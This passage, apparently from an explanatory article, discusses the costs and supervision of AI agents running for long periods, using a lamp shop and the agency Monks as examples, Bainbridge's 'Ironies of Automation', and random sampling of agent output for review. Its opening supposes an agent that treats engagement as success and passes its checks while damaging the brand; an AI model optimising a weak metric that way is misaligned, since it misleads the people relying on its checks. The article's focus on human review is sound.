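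Engagement is a weaker check than a coding test. A post can attract thousands of angry comments, and a widely shared joke may not lead to any sales. An agent that treats engagement as success could pass its checks every day while damaging the brand.

The firm's creative work already shows how checking can become the bottleneck. Agents can produce 50 ideas in ten minutes, and most are usable if the request is conventional. When marketers ask for something bolder, perhaps five of the 50 are acceptable, and ter Haar said that finding them can take more effort than it's worth. Producing ideas faster wouldn't help, because a person would still have to judge them. If judging each idea takes three minutes, finding an acceptable one takes an average of 30 minutes when one in ten is good, compared with just over three minutes when nine in ten are.

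### What continuous running costs

In another of Anthropic's tests, the three-agent harness built a music program in about four hours for $124 in model fees, or $31 an hour. At that rate, running it all day would cost $744, more than the $500 the lamp shop takes in daily from ten $50 orders. Running it for fifteen minutes a day would cost less than $8. Fees vary greatly with the model and the job, but a small shop can't afford to run an agent continuously.

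An agent that sleeps between events avoids most of this, but each waking adds model fees because the agent must reread its record. A program that wakes it only when failed payments rise therefore costs less than an hourly timer. Cloudflare emphasizes the saving on servers, since if 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 run at once. That saves money for a company with many agents, but the owner of a single shop will probably notice the model fees first.

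Monks pays for both staff and model use from what ter Haar calls the "talent budget", so money spent on longer runs can't be spent on people to check them. Because teams keep asking for more tokens, an internal group decides which jobs need the best models and which can use cheaper ones.

Osmani thinks checking 24 hours of an agent's activity takes a lot of people's time. He recommends that agents leave structured evidence, such as test results and separate records of each change, so that reviewers don't have to scroll through logs. Reviewers can then inspect the work faster, but they still have to know what a good result looks like.

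### Bainbridge's argument about supervision

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating most of a job can make the remaining human part harder. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left operators to watch the system and take over when it failed. Operators lose skills they don't practice, and those who have only been watching lack a current picture of the process. People are also poor at paying attention to a screen that rarely changes.

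The operator then has to step in when the automatic system can't handle an unusual situation, which takes more skill than routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems, which rarely need help, may require the greatest investment in operator training. She also noted that early operators of automated plants had learned by running them manually, but their successors wouldn't have that experience.

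A lamp shop owner who left negotiations to an agent for a year would be in a similar position. If the main wholesaler then went bankrupt, the owner might not know who else sells the lamps or what a fair price is. The owner would probably have days to read old emails, while a plant operator may have only minutes to act. But if the checkout broke during the busiest week of the year, the owner would have much less time.

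The usual reply is that people don't need to watch everything. *Harness engineering guide*, the developer kexizeroing's notes on working with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes a system in which agents produce far more than people can read. According to the guide, people in that system set priorities and validate outcomes instead of supervising each step, because mistakes are quick to correct and waiting causes long delays.

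Reviewing a random sample of an agent's work is likely to catch mistakes it repeats often, but not mistakes it makes once. Suppose the lamp shop's agent answers 50 messages a day and the owner reads a random 10% of them. A mistake that appears in 22 messages has about a 90% chance of turning up in the sample, since $1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$. A mistake that appears once has only a 10% chance. Random review therefore works well for a wrong returns policy that the agent repeats to everyone, but a contract that could ruin the shop needs approval before the agent signs it. The sample should also be random because an owner who reads only the messages the agent flags will miss any problem the agent doesn't recognize.

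Selective review saves attention, but it doesn't fully answer the argument about skill. Reading five emails a day won't teach an owner how to negotiate with a wholesaler. Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practice on a simulator if manual control was impractical. The shop's owner could likewise handle some complaints personally and negotiate one supply order each season.

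Ter Haar told Digiday that Monks is considering a related measure, deliberately slowing down strategy and creative staff, who are tempted to let an agent "just go do it". Agents have cut some two-week jobs to two days, and he thinks it's fine for people to spend those two days working through the problem themselves.
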